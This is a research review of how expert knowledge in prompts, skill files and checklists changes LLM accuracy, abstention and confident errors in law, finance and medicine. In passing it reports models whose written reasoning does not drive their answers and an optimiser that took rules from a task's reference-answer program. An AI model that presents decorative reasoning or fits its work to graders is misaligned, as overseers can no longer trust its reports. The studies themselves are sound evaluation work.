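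### Models that have learned to reason

Prescribed steps can worsen the answers of models that already reason before they answer. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models analyse insider-trading cases, drawn from 1,389 official Chinese documents, and decide who was liable. One prompt contained only a role, the task and the case. Another added a sequence of steps that legal experts had distilled from real cases: how the inside information arose, who knew of it, the trades, the illegal gains, the applicable law and the penalty.

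The researchers measured how many of the findings recorded by legal annotators also appeared in the model's analysis. They also had a model judge, DeepSeek-R1, grade how complete and logical each analysis was.

| Model | Findings matched, plain prompt | Findings matched, expert steps | Judge's score, plain prompt | Judge's score, expert steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 71.8% | 68.5 | 89.0 |
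| Lawyer-LLM (legal model) | 45.9% | 52.6% | 27.7 | 65.2 |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 63.6% | 67.4% | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 65.7% | 55.5% | 93.7 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 65.8% | 58.6% | 94.8 | 62.7 |

All four legal models improved on both measures, but the judge's score fell for five of the seven reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 graded its own work, so its scores for itself are somewhat suspect. But it also matched fewer of the annotators' findings, even though the prescribed steps named several things the annotators had recorded.

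Legal experts who examined the cases reported that the prescribed steps led reasoning models to misapply the law and make up parts of the analysis. If a case never states the illegal gains, for example, a model that has to fill in that step might invent a figure, and the prompt would have helped cause a confident error. Yu and colleagues did not report how often models invented something, but they found that models produced better analyses when they planned their own steps first than when they followed the experts' order.

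The models probably differ because reasoning models learn during training to work through a problem before answering, so a prompt no longer has to ask for it. In the finance results, the best of the four prompts raised Qwen3-8B from 74.4% to 82.4%, while its reasoning version scored 88.2% with the question alone.

Pushkin and colleagues found a similar shift on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. They compared prompts containing worked solutions from the test's training set with simpler prompts. The table gives each model's best result with worked solutions.

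| Model | Worked examples (best result) | Question alone | "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.3% | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.6% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Mathstral-7B (trained for mathematics) | 74.2% | 83.8% | 86.1% |

Llama, which had no special training in reasoning, needed some prompting to work through the problem. Mathstral's score fell by almost 10 points when the prompt included the worked examples. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that having to adopt someone else's style and format distracted the model. With examples it had generated itself, Mathstral scored 81.6% to 85.5%, close to its scores without examples.

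Format also directly affected the measured error rate. With one worked example, Qwen scored 3.0% when a program looked for the answer in the test set's format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked the model to state the final number. A prompt that only taught the model where to put its answer could therefore appear to greatly improve its mathematical ability.

These three models are small, and better ones have since replaced them. But *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Meincke and his colleagues, that asking reasoning models to think step by step had minimal benefit. Meincke also worked on the Wharton persona tests.

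A pharmacist using a strong model from late 2026 probably gains little by telling it to list the medicines before checking them, since it would most likely do so anyway. The order of steps she specifies is more likely to matter if the model couldn't otherwise know it, for example if her hospital requires ruling out every allergy before considering a dose. The same may be true of longer written procedures for models that use tools.

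### Whether the written steps decide the answer

An expert may want the model to write out its reasoning steps even if they don't improve accuracy, so that she can check them. Checking them is useful only if the model's answer depends on them. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, using 14 models and questions from four medical benchmarks.

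In one test, researchers changed a clinically important detail in the question, such as the patient's age, a negation or a word for severity. For example, they changed "Which drug is given to prevent acute mountain sickness?" to ask about chronic mountain sickness. Llama-3.1-8B still wrote its reasoning about the acute form and gave the same answer, acetazolamide. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the change did not appear in the reasoning and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of cases. The change appeared in the reasoning in only 10.5% of cases.

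Keeping the same answer was usually not a mistake. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. The concern is that the models' reasoning made little mention of changes a doctor would have remarked on. A model could take a new detail into account without writing it down, so the researchers tried two other approaches.

Researchers damaged the models' written reasoning by cutting it short, deleting or reordering steps, replacing a key term or inserting filler, then had each model continue from it to an answer. For 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points. But the models could still see the question, so they may have solved it from scratch when the reasoning no longer made sense.

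Finally, they compared step-by-step reasoning with direct answers on nine open models. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of direct answers, and Llama-3.1-8B did 12.1 points worse when it reasoned. This seems to conflict with the finance results, where asking for similar reasoning added 6.8 points on average. The type of question may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which step-by-step reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems. Finance exams involve a lot of calculation, while many medical exam questions depend on recall.

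If these results carry over to prescribed steps, a model could fill in every step the pharmacist laid out but reach its verdict some other way. She could still catch a false statement in a step, but steps that look correct would not be good evidence that the verdict depended on them. Xu and colleagues used general requests for reasoning, and prescribing the steps might make the answer depend on them more. In two models, though, prompts designed to make the answer depend on the reasoning hardly changed the results.

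The models whose reasoning the researchers could read had at most 14 billion parameters. For one of them, a small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 50.9% of cases, well below the average. Larger reasoning models may do better still. A pharmacist can run a version of the test by replacing simvastatin in the notes with pravastatin, which CYP3A4 hardly breaks down. The step about how the body clears the drug should change, and so should the conclusion based on it.

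### Accuracy and confident errors

None of these studies measured confident errors. The finance, mathematics and Japanese law experiments measured accuracy, and the Chinese exam study added partial credit. Chai and Zomorrodi measured how many correct options the models chose, and they note that fixed lists of options can't reveal hallucinations. Yu and colleagues graded the quality of the analysis. Xu and colleagues examined whether answers depend on reasoning, but did not examine calibration.

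Most of the experiments also gave the models no way to abstain, so one of the three effects, a gain from withholding answers, is unlikely. The accuracy gains on the finance exam therefore mostly reflect more right answers, though some may reflect changes in how many answers the models finished in a usable form.

But confident errors may not have fallen along with total errors. Qwen3-8B-Base gave about 380 wrong answers with the question alone and about 200 with the expert diagrams. If it had expressed doubt about half of the 380 and none of the 200, confident errors would have risen slightly, from about 190 to 200, even though accuracy improved by 17 points.

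## Written work procedures for models that use tools

Giving a strong model a fixed order of steps seems to add little when it answers from the prompt alone. But when the model can also search databases and run programs, the steps determine what information it gets. For example, a pharmacist writing the steps can specify where to find the current medicine list and which interaction table to check, as well as the order in which to reason.

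She can put this procedure in a skill file, which the model can open during a task. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish a skill from a tool, which performs a single action, and from a plan, which a model makes for one task and then discards. A skill remains available for later tasks and includes conditions for using it and for stopping.

A skill file is usually a small folder. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several harnesses (the programs that connect a model to files and tools) now support it. The model reads the folder in stages, as in this invented example for checking prescriptions.

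| Part | Example | When the model reads or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Prescription check. Use before approving any new medicine." | At the start of every task |
| Instructions | "Get the medicine list from the patient record. Look up every pair in the interaction table. Then run the dose script." | When it decides that the description fits the task |
| Reference file | The hospital's own interaction table | When it reaches that step |
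| Script | A program that calculates the dose from the latest kidney result | When it reaches that step |

This saves space because the model doesn't have to read all of the hospital's procedures. But unlike a rule in the prompt, a rule in a skill file has no effect if the model never opens the file.

### SkillsBench

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested how much skill files help on 87 tasks from eight fields. They estimate that a specialist would need one to four hours for 53 of the tasks and more than four hours for another 28. Each task comes with skill files written by people, which can explain how to approach a type of problem but are not allowed to contain the answer.

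The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, running each one three times per task with the files and three times without. A program checked the finished work. With the files, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%.

Every configuration improved with the files, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 4.1 percentage points while GLM 5.1 gained 25.7. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate with the files, at 67.3%, up from 51.5% without them. The gain also varied with the harness for Claude Opus 4.7, which improved by 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands.

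| Field | Without files | With files | Gain (points) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 14 |
| Media and content production | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 9 |
| Office work | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 14 |
| Software engineering | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 16 |
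| Mathematics and operations research | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 8 |

Li and colleagues suggest that skill files help most where the models' training covered the procedures least. One finance task asked for an analysis of hedge funds' holdings, using reports the funds submit to the US securities regulator. Without the files, no configuration passed. Some couldn't find the right reports, and others misread the tables. The skill file helped models find the right reports by explaining how to query the regulator's database. It also explained how the reports are laid out and how to compare quarters. With the file, the pass rate rose to 68.5%.

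The ten tasks that improved most gained an average of 67 points each, and together they account for nearly half of the total improvement across all 87 tasks.

### Files that did not help

Thirteen tasks had lower pass rates with the files, but the losses were small. The two largest were 7.4 percentage points each, or four of the 54 runs in each condition, so some of the 13 losses may be due to chance.

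Li and colleagues also read the records of individual runs and found three ways a file could do harm. Some files recommended a method that was correct but too elaborate for the task. Others led the model to abandon its own better approach, or to use software that failed and that the model couldn't fix. The researchers recommend that each file explain when its procedure does not apply and include a simpler fallback.

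Tasks with many files, or with very long ones, gained less.

| Files supplied with the task | Tasks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 23 | 18.0 |
| Two or three | 43 | 19.0 |
| Four or more | 21 | 10.1 |

| Length of the instructions | Tasks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 22 | 19.0 |
| Second quarter | 22 | 21.5 |
| Longer than the median, except the longest 5% | 38 | 14.5 |
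| Longest 5% | 5 | 0.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that focused files work better than exhaustive ones. This is plausible, but they compared files from different tasks rather than short and long files for the same task. Tasks that need long instructions may be harder to teach, and the group with the longest files contains only five tasks. The setup may also have put long files at a disadvantage. According to the paper, the model could process at most 8,000 tokens at once and the oldest material was dropped first, so a long file would have left less room for the work. A pharmacist should probably still leave out textbook material that the model can already supply.

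### Files written by models

In three configurations, the researchers also had the model write its own skill files. One session studied the task and wrote the files without solving it, and a fresh session then did the task with only those files. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skill files. Human-written files raised pass rates by 18.2 to 24.8 points in the same configurations.

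Bad advice was only one of the reasons. The researchers examined twelve runs from two of the configurations, and in ten of them the model never opened the files. In the third configuration, writing the file sometimes took effort away from the task.

When a model did use its own file, it could rely on a wrong assumption in that file without checking it. In a task to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan, the model-written file stated that the scan's coordinates were in millimetres and included a script that converted them. Both runs used the script and gave a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand, although every other step was right. The human-written file warned against assuming millimetres.

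Ten days after these runs, the test changed to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the units may have been less clear than the human-written file suggested. The runs still show how a procedure can produce a confident error. If the model had stated its assumption about the units, a user could have checked it in seconds.

### How far the gains carry over

A typical skill file would probably produce a smaller gain than the 16.6-point average, because the researchers chose files of above-average quality and rejected tasks where the files made no measurable difference. Some of the most helpful files also specified the exact output format that the tests checked, which is useful knowledge but not quite expertise in the field.

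Li and colleagues also point out that they had no control file of the same length, so they can't rule out that part of the gain came only from giving the model more text. Testing this would require adding an irrelevant file of equal length, as in placebo-controlled studies of skill files.

In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that some SkillsBench files come close to a step-by-step solution. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 84 SkillsBench tasks and made the right files progressively harder to find.

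| What the model had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| The right files, with an instruction to open them all | 55.4% |
| The right files, with the choice left to the model | 51.2% |
| The right files mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5% |
| A search tool and 34,000 files, including the right ones | 40.1% |
| The same search tool, with the right files removed | 38.4% |
| No files | 35.4% |

More than half of the gain disappeared when the right files were mixed with irrelevant ones. Claude opened all the right files in only 49% of runs when it had the choice, and in 31% when irrelevant files were mixed in. Two weaker models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, did slightly worse in the last search condition than with no files, perhaps because they followed instructions that did not fit the task.

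Li and colleagues say that finding the file is usually not the main problem, but this varies widely in their data. GPT-5.5 opened a relevant file in 99.2% of its Codex runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 54.0% of its OpenHands runs. A model may also open a file and not follow it, so *Skill-Use* (2026) scores the two separately. A hospital with hundreds of procedures could avoid part of the problem by naming in the main prompt the file to open for every prescription.

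### Who has to write the expertise

Tao, Wu and colleagues found in *Skill∞* (October 2026) that a model can write better procedures if it can test them. The poor results from model-written files therefore may not mean that people have to write the procedures.

The system starts from a generic file that contains no knowledge of the task. GPT-6 Luna attempts a training version of the task with this file. A second copy of the model reads the record of the attempt, identifies what went wrong and revises the file, and a third copy reviews the revision. The system tries up to four revisions per file. It does this by following a written procedure that it had earlier improved in the same way.

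The researchers then tested the finished files on 83 SkillsBench tasks. Files the model wrote without this feedback had a pass rate of 42.9%, again lower than with no file.

| Field | Tasks | No file | Human-written | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
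| Finance | 9 | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Office work | 14 | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Media | 9 | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| All tasks | 83 | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

The overall lead of 4.3 points depends heavily on the five mathematics tasks and would be just over one point without them. In cybersecurity, science and finance combined, human-written files added about 15 points and optimised files about 3. This gap shrank to 2 or 3 points when the researchers used another model or harness, so human authors may not have a large lasting advantage in these fields.

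An earlier optimiser also shows how much the comparison depends on the setup. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported 56.8% for its optimised files with Claude Opus 4.6, against 43.6% for human-written ones. When Tao and colleagues ran the same method with GPT-6 Luna, it scored 54.5%, slightly below the human-written files.

The optimisers also had the advantage of working on a training version of each task, while the human authors were supposed to write for a whole class of problems. In Tao and colleagues' system, the model that revised the files could also read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions.

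One task, for example, was to export the parts of a 3D scene, which required a rule for assigning pieces to nested groups. The first attempt got the rule wrong. The model then found the correct rule in the program that had generated the reference answers and wrote it into the skill file. The task's pass rate rose from 0% to 100%.

In this case, people still supplied the expertise, but as a worked answer instead of a procedure. Experts may therefore not need to write the procedure if they can provide solved cases and a reliable way to check new answers. For example, a pharmacist could mark 50 old prescriptions as safe or unsafe.

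Tao and colleagues note that their method only suits work that a program can grade. A program can check whether a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" matches the pharmacist's, but it can't easily assess whether a warning to a doctor was clear enough. Also, nothing steers the optimiser towards adding instructions about expressing doubt unless the tests reward it.

### A diagnostic procedure approved by clinicians

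Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, began with a written procedure describing how specialists diagnose rare genetic diseases. GPT-5.4 followed it on 50 cases with known diagnoses, and Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each attempt against a marking scheme designed by experts and suggested changes to the procedure. A clinician accepted a change only if it was medically sound, rather than merely suited to the test cases, and did not worsen the results. The researchers froze the procedure after 42 rounds, 17 of which led to changes, and call the resulting system liteOdyssey.

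The procedure has eight phases, from a first impression to a ranked list of five diagnoses, and it specifies which tools to use in each. The tools search databases of symptoms, genes and diseases, as well as the medical literature. Many of the rules are about how to search and how to weigh the results:

- Give unusual symptoms more weight than common ones. More than 400 genes are linked to seizures, but only three to a certain kind of bump on the heel.
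- Do not count it against a gene that an expert-reviewed database omits it, because that database covers only 1,680 of about 20,000 genes.
- Search the literature for the patient's most distinctive symptoms without naming the suspected disease, since a search that names it will tend to find papers about it.

In one case, GPT-5.4 alone noted thickened bones and listed several better-known bone disorders. With liteOdyssey, it used 29 tool calls to search for genes that matched the whole set of symptoms and found *SMAD4*, which led to the correct diagnosis, Myhre syndrome.

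On 1,243 public cases covering 722 diseases, the system ranked the correct disease first in 59.3%, compared with 26.5% for GPT-5.4 alone. For the 679 diseases that had not come up during development, the figures were 59.0% and 25.9%, so the procedure did more than record answers to the first 50 cases. The procedure also helped other models. With it, the much smaller Qwen3.6 reached 57.2% on the larger of the two public case collections, close to GPT-5.4's 59.6%, but only 40.3% on the other, where GPT-5.4 reached 58.6%.

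Results were much weaker for 515 real patients whose diseases had remained undiagnosed after a standard work-up. The researchers used GPT-5.3 and first adapted the procedure to such patients, using 50 of the 515. The correct disease ranked first for 20.4% of patients with liteOdyssey and 16.7% without it, a gain of 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 6.8). Physicians who did not know which system had produced each list also rated liteOdyssey's lists somewhat higher.

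These patients often had atypical symptoms, which makes database searches less useful. The public cases may also have been easier for a system that could search the literature, because such collections draw on published case reports, and a search could find the report a case came from.

### How much the procedure itself contributed

The baseline in these comparisons had no tools, so the gain on the public cases reflects both the procedure and access to medical databases. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added the parts one at a time, using GPT-5.4 and three sets of public cases. They scored these answers by exact disease codes, which gives slightly lower figures.

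| What GPT-5.4 had | LIRICAL (370 cases) | PhenoPacket, hard-to-index diseases (150) | PhenoPacket, broader sample (573) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A basic prompt | 34.3% | 6.0% | 10.1% |
| A detailed prompt written by GPT-5.5 | 36.8% | 4.7% | 10.1% |
| The detailed prompt and access to the databases | 44.9% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| The full procedure and its specialised tools | 55.9% | 60.7% | 56.4% |

Across all 1,093 cases, accuracy rose by about 39 points. The model-written prompt added less than one point, access to the databases about 26, and the full procedure with its tools about 12.

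The last step produced the largest gain in the first two sets but not in the third, which contains more than half of the cases. The paper nevertheless describes it as the largest gain. The step helped most with diseases that were recent or poorly indexed, raising accuracy from 30.7% to 60.7%. Knowing how to search probably helps most when a simple search doesn't find the answer.

Even these 12 points don't isolate the effect of the written expertise, because the last step also replaced plain database access with purpose-built tools, including one that ranks genes by how unusual the matching symptoms are. On the other hand, the researchers had chosen the databases while developing the procedure, so the third row already included some expertise. They didn't test a version whose changes no clinician had approved, so the experiment doesn't show how much that approval added.

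### Confidence in the remaining failures

As with the finance exams, a higher success rate doesn't show that confident errors fell. SkillsBench records only a pass or a fail, so a wrong spreadsheet fails whether the model presents it as correct or flags a figure for checking.

The last column of the next table assumes that half of the failures without expert help were confident errors. It shows how far that share would have to rise with the help for the number of confident errors to stay the same.

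| Comparison | Failures without expert help | Failures with it | Confident share that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 66.1% | 49.5% | 67% |
| liteOdyssey, public cases | 73.5% | 40.7% | 90% |
| liteOdyssey, real patients | 83.3% | 79.6% | 52% |

liteOdyssey almost certainly reduced confidently wrong answers on the public cases, unless nearly all of its remaining wrong answers were worded confidently. For the real patients, a very small change in how confidently the model's answers are worded could cancel the gain.

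A written procedure could make confidently wrong answers more or less common. A model that has completed every step and can cite a database may sound surer of a wrong answer. But a procedure can limit confidence directly. liteOdyssey labels each diagnosis as high, moderate or low confidence, and its rules forbid "high" in some situations, for example when the patient has few symptoms and most of them are general.

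Nguyen and colleagues report these labels for only some of the mistakes, namely 85 cases that the baseline had got right and liteOdyssey got wrong. In 70 of them the label was low or moderate, and in 15 it was high. (The paper puts such losses at 1.4% to 2.4% of cases, but 85 would be 6.8% of 1,243, so the 85 may combine several models.)

The researchers take this as a sign that the system flags its own errors. That inference holds only if correct diagnoses had low or moderate labels much less often than wrong ones. GPT-5.4 with liteOdyssey also got 506 of the public cases wrong, so even if all 85 errors came from that model, they leave out more than 400 of its mistakes.

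Like most benchmarks, SkillsBench gives no credit for withholding an answer, so a model that stopped to ask about the units of the 3D scan would have failed the task. liteOdyssey's procedure sets confidence to low when a patient has at most three symptoms, all very general, and suggests saying that there is too little information for a confident diagnosis. But it still requires five diagnoses, and a lucky first guess counts as a full success.

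## Checklists for missing evidence and permission not to answer

Stopping to ask for missing information is often right in a pharmacy, unlike in most benchmarks, and a prompt can encourage it in several ways.

| Instruction | Example | What it leaves to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Item checklist | "Confirm whether the patient could be pregnant and which units each lab result is in." | Looking for each item and stopping if one is missing |
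| Evidence check | "List the evidence you have and the evidence you lack. Then judge whether you have enough to answer." | Working out which facts this case requires |
| Permission to abstain | "If you are unsure, give no verdict." | Noticing a reason to be unsure |

Of these, only the item checklist contains knowledge of the field. A blood glucose of 20 is dangerously low in one common unit and very high in another, so a model that assumes the wrong unit could confidently recommend the opposite of what the patient needs. A lawyer's checklist might start with the jurisdiction, because the deadline for suing over a broken contract is usually six years in England and five in Scotland.

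In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, two models advised a woman on how to improve a question she wanted to ask. She thought she might be pregnant and was taking a drug for acne. GPT-4o asked for details of the drug, because some acne drugs can harm a fetus. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, raised six topics, including home pregnancy tests and contraception, but not the drug, which was isotretinoin and can cause severe birth defects. A checklist that asked for the name of every medicine might have prevented OpenBioLLM's omission, though GPT-4o did not need one.

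A checklist covers only the gaps its author thought of. An evidence check can catch others, but only if the model identifies what is missing. Permission to abstain depends on the model being uncertain, so it is unlikely to prevent high-confidence errors.

Models can identify missing information while they reason and still give a definite answer, according to *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026). An instruction to look for gaps should therefore also specify what to do about them.

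### Item checklists are mostly untested

There seem to be no published controlled experiments on whether a field-specific checklist in an expert's prompt reduces confident errors. The closest study is *Less Back-and-Forth* (2026), which covers general tasks such as planning and coding. Prompts improved with a checklist led to better answers (7.50 out of 8 on average) than raw prompts or prompts that had the model ask clarifying questions first. This suggests that filling in the details beforehand can work better than waiting for the model to ask. But the scores measured general answer quality, not whether the answers were true.

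Researchers more often use expert checklists to grade answers, as in *ExpertLongBench* (2025) and *Gavel* (2026). *Guideline-Incorporated Large Language Model-Driven Evaluation of Medical Records Using MedCheckLLM* describes a system that turns a clinical guideline into a checklist and has a model check doctors' reports against it. Either kind of checklist could go into a prompt, but evidence that it works for grading would not show that it prevents errors.

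One experiment, in *CARE* (2026), compares field-specific criteria with generic ones when a model checks medical summaries and flags possible omissions for review. Field-specific criteria reduced the share of flags from 26.4% to 21.7% for chest X-ray reports, raised it from 29.3% to 33.0% for conversations between doctors and patients, and made little difference on two of the other three datasets. The system kept missed errors within its set limit with both sets of criteria, so the choice of criteria mainly changed how much a person had to review.

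A checklist may be most useful when the model has a lot to read. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) contains 1,500 questions about facts that are absent from patients' records, so the right answer is always "insufficient information". Four models answered anyway in 1% to 12% of cases when given only the latest visit, and in 9% to 30% when given the full record. About half of the full-record answers contained made-up values. A checklist that named the fact in question might get a model to search for it properly, but the benchmark did not test this.

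### A controlled test of an evidence check

Advice on prompting often includes evidence checks. For example, *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models* recommends telling models used in intensive care to state when evidence is weak, conflicting or absent. Afrasyab (2026) tested a more elaborate version in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*.

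The cases came from questions that doctors asked at work, conversations about health, and published case reports. In many of them, Afrasyab removed clinical details or test results. Four models answered the same 300 items under two prompts, which gives 1,200 pairs of answers. The standard prompt asked for an answer "as accurately and safely as possible". The other prompt, which contained no medical knowledge, had four headings (evidence present, evidence missing, sufficiency judgment, answer) and told the model to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if the information was insufficient.

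A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, judged whether each answer was unsafely overconfident. An answer counted as overconfident if it gave a definite diagnosis, treatment or plan based on insufficient or contradictory information, without expressing doubt or asking for what was missing. Such an answer may still be correct, so it is not necessarily a confident error.

| Model | Unsafe answers, standard prompt | Unsafe answers, evidence check | Change in correct diagnoses on complete cases |
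|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 15.3% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 50.7% | −58 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 27.0% | −2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 5.7% | −10 points |
| All | 49.3% | 24.7% | −30 points |

The evidence check turned 348 unsafe answers into safe ones and 52 safe answers into unsafe ones. It helped most with the doctors' questions from which Afrasyab had removed details, where the rate of unsafe answers fell by 31.6 percentage points. For case reports with full information, the rate fell only from 64.0% to 57.3%, which may be due to chance.

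Afrasyab also examined a sample of the answers that became safe. Most were requests for specific data or refusals to give a diagnosis, and vague hedging was rare. The drop therefore came mainly from abstention rather than different wording.

The models often failed to identify the evidence that Afrasyab had removed. They asked for missing information in 63.8% of answers, up from 10.6%, but identified the removed evidence in only 19.4%, up from 8.3%. At most 748 of the 1,200 cases had something removed, so even if every identification came from those cases, the models found the missing evidence in less than a third of them. An item checklist might help here, because an expert can name the test that the model doesn't ask for.

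To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Afrasyab ran two more versions on 120 of the items.

| Prompt | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.7% |
| Headings, with a request to say whether the information is sufficient | 37.7% |
| Headings, with the instruction to avoid definite answers if it is not | 22.9% |
| Headings, with an order to commit to an answer | 79.8% |

The headings alone account for 9.0 points of the drop, and the abstention instruction accounts for another 14.8. The last row shows that the judge was not simply giving answers better scores for having the headings, and that one line can undo an evidence check. With the order to commit, 31.0% of the answers recommended a potentially harmful treatment, compared with 10.0% for the headings alone.

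A heading for missing evidence already prompts the model to look for gaps, so the headings are not a pure placebo. Afrasyab didn't report results for the abstention instruction by itself, so that instruction might produce most of the effect without any headings. For Claude and GPT-5.5, two rewordings of the full prompt, one of them without headings, worked about as well as the original.

### The cost in correct diagnoses

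An abstention counted as safe even if the model had enough information to answer, so Afrasyab used another model to grade 330 pairs of answers to complete cases with a known diagnosis. With the evidence check, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3% and abstentions rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

If no answer counted as both correct and withheld, wrong diagnoses fell from about 7% to 3%. The evidence check lost about 30 right answers for every 4 wrong ones it prevented. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lost about 31 right answers and prevented 3 wrong ones. On complete cases, then, the evidence check was hardly better than prompt C, the hypothetical prompt that withheld a random third of the answers.

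The average hides large differences between models. Gemini's correct diagnoses fell from 75% to 17%, while GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing. The four models' losses average 19 points, not 30, so between 40% and 50% of the 330 pairs must have come from Gemini. The same prompt could be worth using with GPT-5.5 but useless with Gemini, and a hospital that measured only unsafe answers could not tell which was true of its own model.

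### How far the judge can be trusted

A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, found a drop of 13.1 points on the same 1,200 pairs, about half the drop found by the first judge. Across all the answers that both models judged, Sonnet rated 1,147 safe that GPT-5.4-nano had rated unsafe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. The paper's definition of "unsafe" may partly explain the disagreement. In one place, an answer must lack both an expression of doubt and a request for information to count as unsafe, but in another, lacking either one seems to be enough.

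Three doctors then rated samples of the answers without knowing the model, the prompt or the judges' verdicts. In a sample of 120, they considered 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano had flagged 44%. In another sample, the doctors could assess 46 answers on which the judges disagreed, and they sided with Sonnet every time. Afrasyab excluded one doctor's ratings of this second sample because they looked machine-made. GPT-5.4-nano rarely missed an answer that the doctors called unsafe, but this finding is based on only six to eight such answers.

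The evidence check probably reduced unsafe answers, since both judges rated fewer answers unsafe with it. But by the doctors' standard, few answers were unsafe to begin with, so the drop was probably much smaller than 25 points. The first judge also rated a high share of answers to complete cases unsafe, which suggests that this judge was too strict, because a definite diagnosis is often appropriate when the information is complete.

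Afrasyab, the paper's only author, founded Kinvectum AB, the healthcare consultancy and technology company that funded it. Afrasyab writes that the funder had no role in the design, which is hard to reconcile with its founder having conceived the study. Afrasyab also reports that the company has no ties to the models' developers, and describes the prompt's drawbacks in detail.

### Invented details and unanswerable questions

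A cautionary prompt can also target false information in a case. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 300 patient cases that each contained one invented lab test, sign or condition. The models elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of cases on average. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average to 44%, and lowered the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature, which makes output less random, did not help.

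Newer models have replaced the ones tested and may react differently to the invented details and to the warning. Every case contained an invented detail, so the experiment can't show whether the warning also made models doubt real tests. A pharmacist would want to know this before using a similar warning, because real but rare drugs can look invented.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. A carefully written system prompt made models abstain more often, but the researchers doubt that it improved the models' reasoning about uncertainty. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

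Training models to reason lowered abstention by 24% on average in the two models the researchers compared with their earlier versions. The reasoning models often made up the missing context and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

Later results on whether reasoning helps models abstain are mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions for robots, found that GPT-5.4 models abstained less when they reasoned more. In *CLEAR* (2026), reasoning improved abstention on medical questions for most of the 17 models. The results may differ because the medical questions included an option not to answer, whereas a model planning a robot's actions has to raise the objection itself.

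Even with an explicit instruction to abstain, strong models are much worse than human experts at judging when not to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested several such instructions on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 2.5, using questions about images and documents. It scored abstention on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best combination of model and instruction scored about 0.34, compared with an estimated 0.83 for human experts.

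### Whether models act on their own confidence

Permission to abstain should work best if a model's decision to answer depends on how sure it is. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that it does. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without a way to abstain and then with one. The second prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". (In fact, every question had one.)

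| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 637 | 363 | 0 |
| Option and warning | 300 | 134 | 566 |
| Withholding 566 answers at random | 276 | 158 | 566 |

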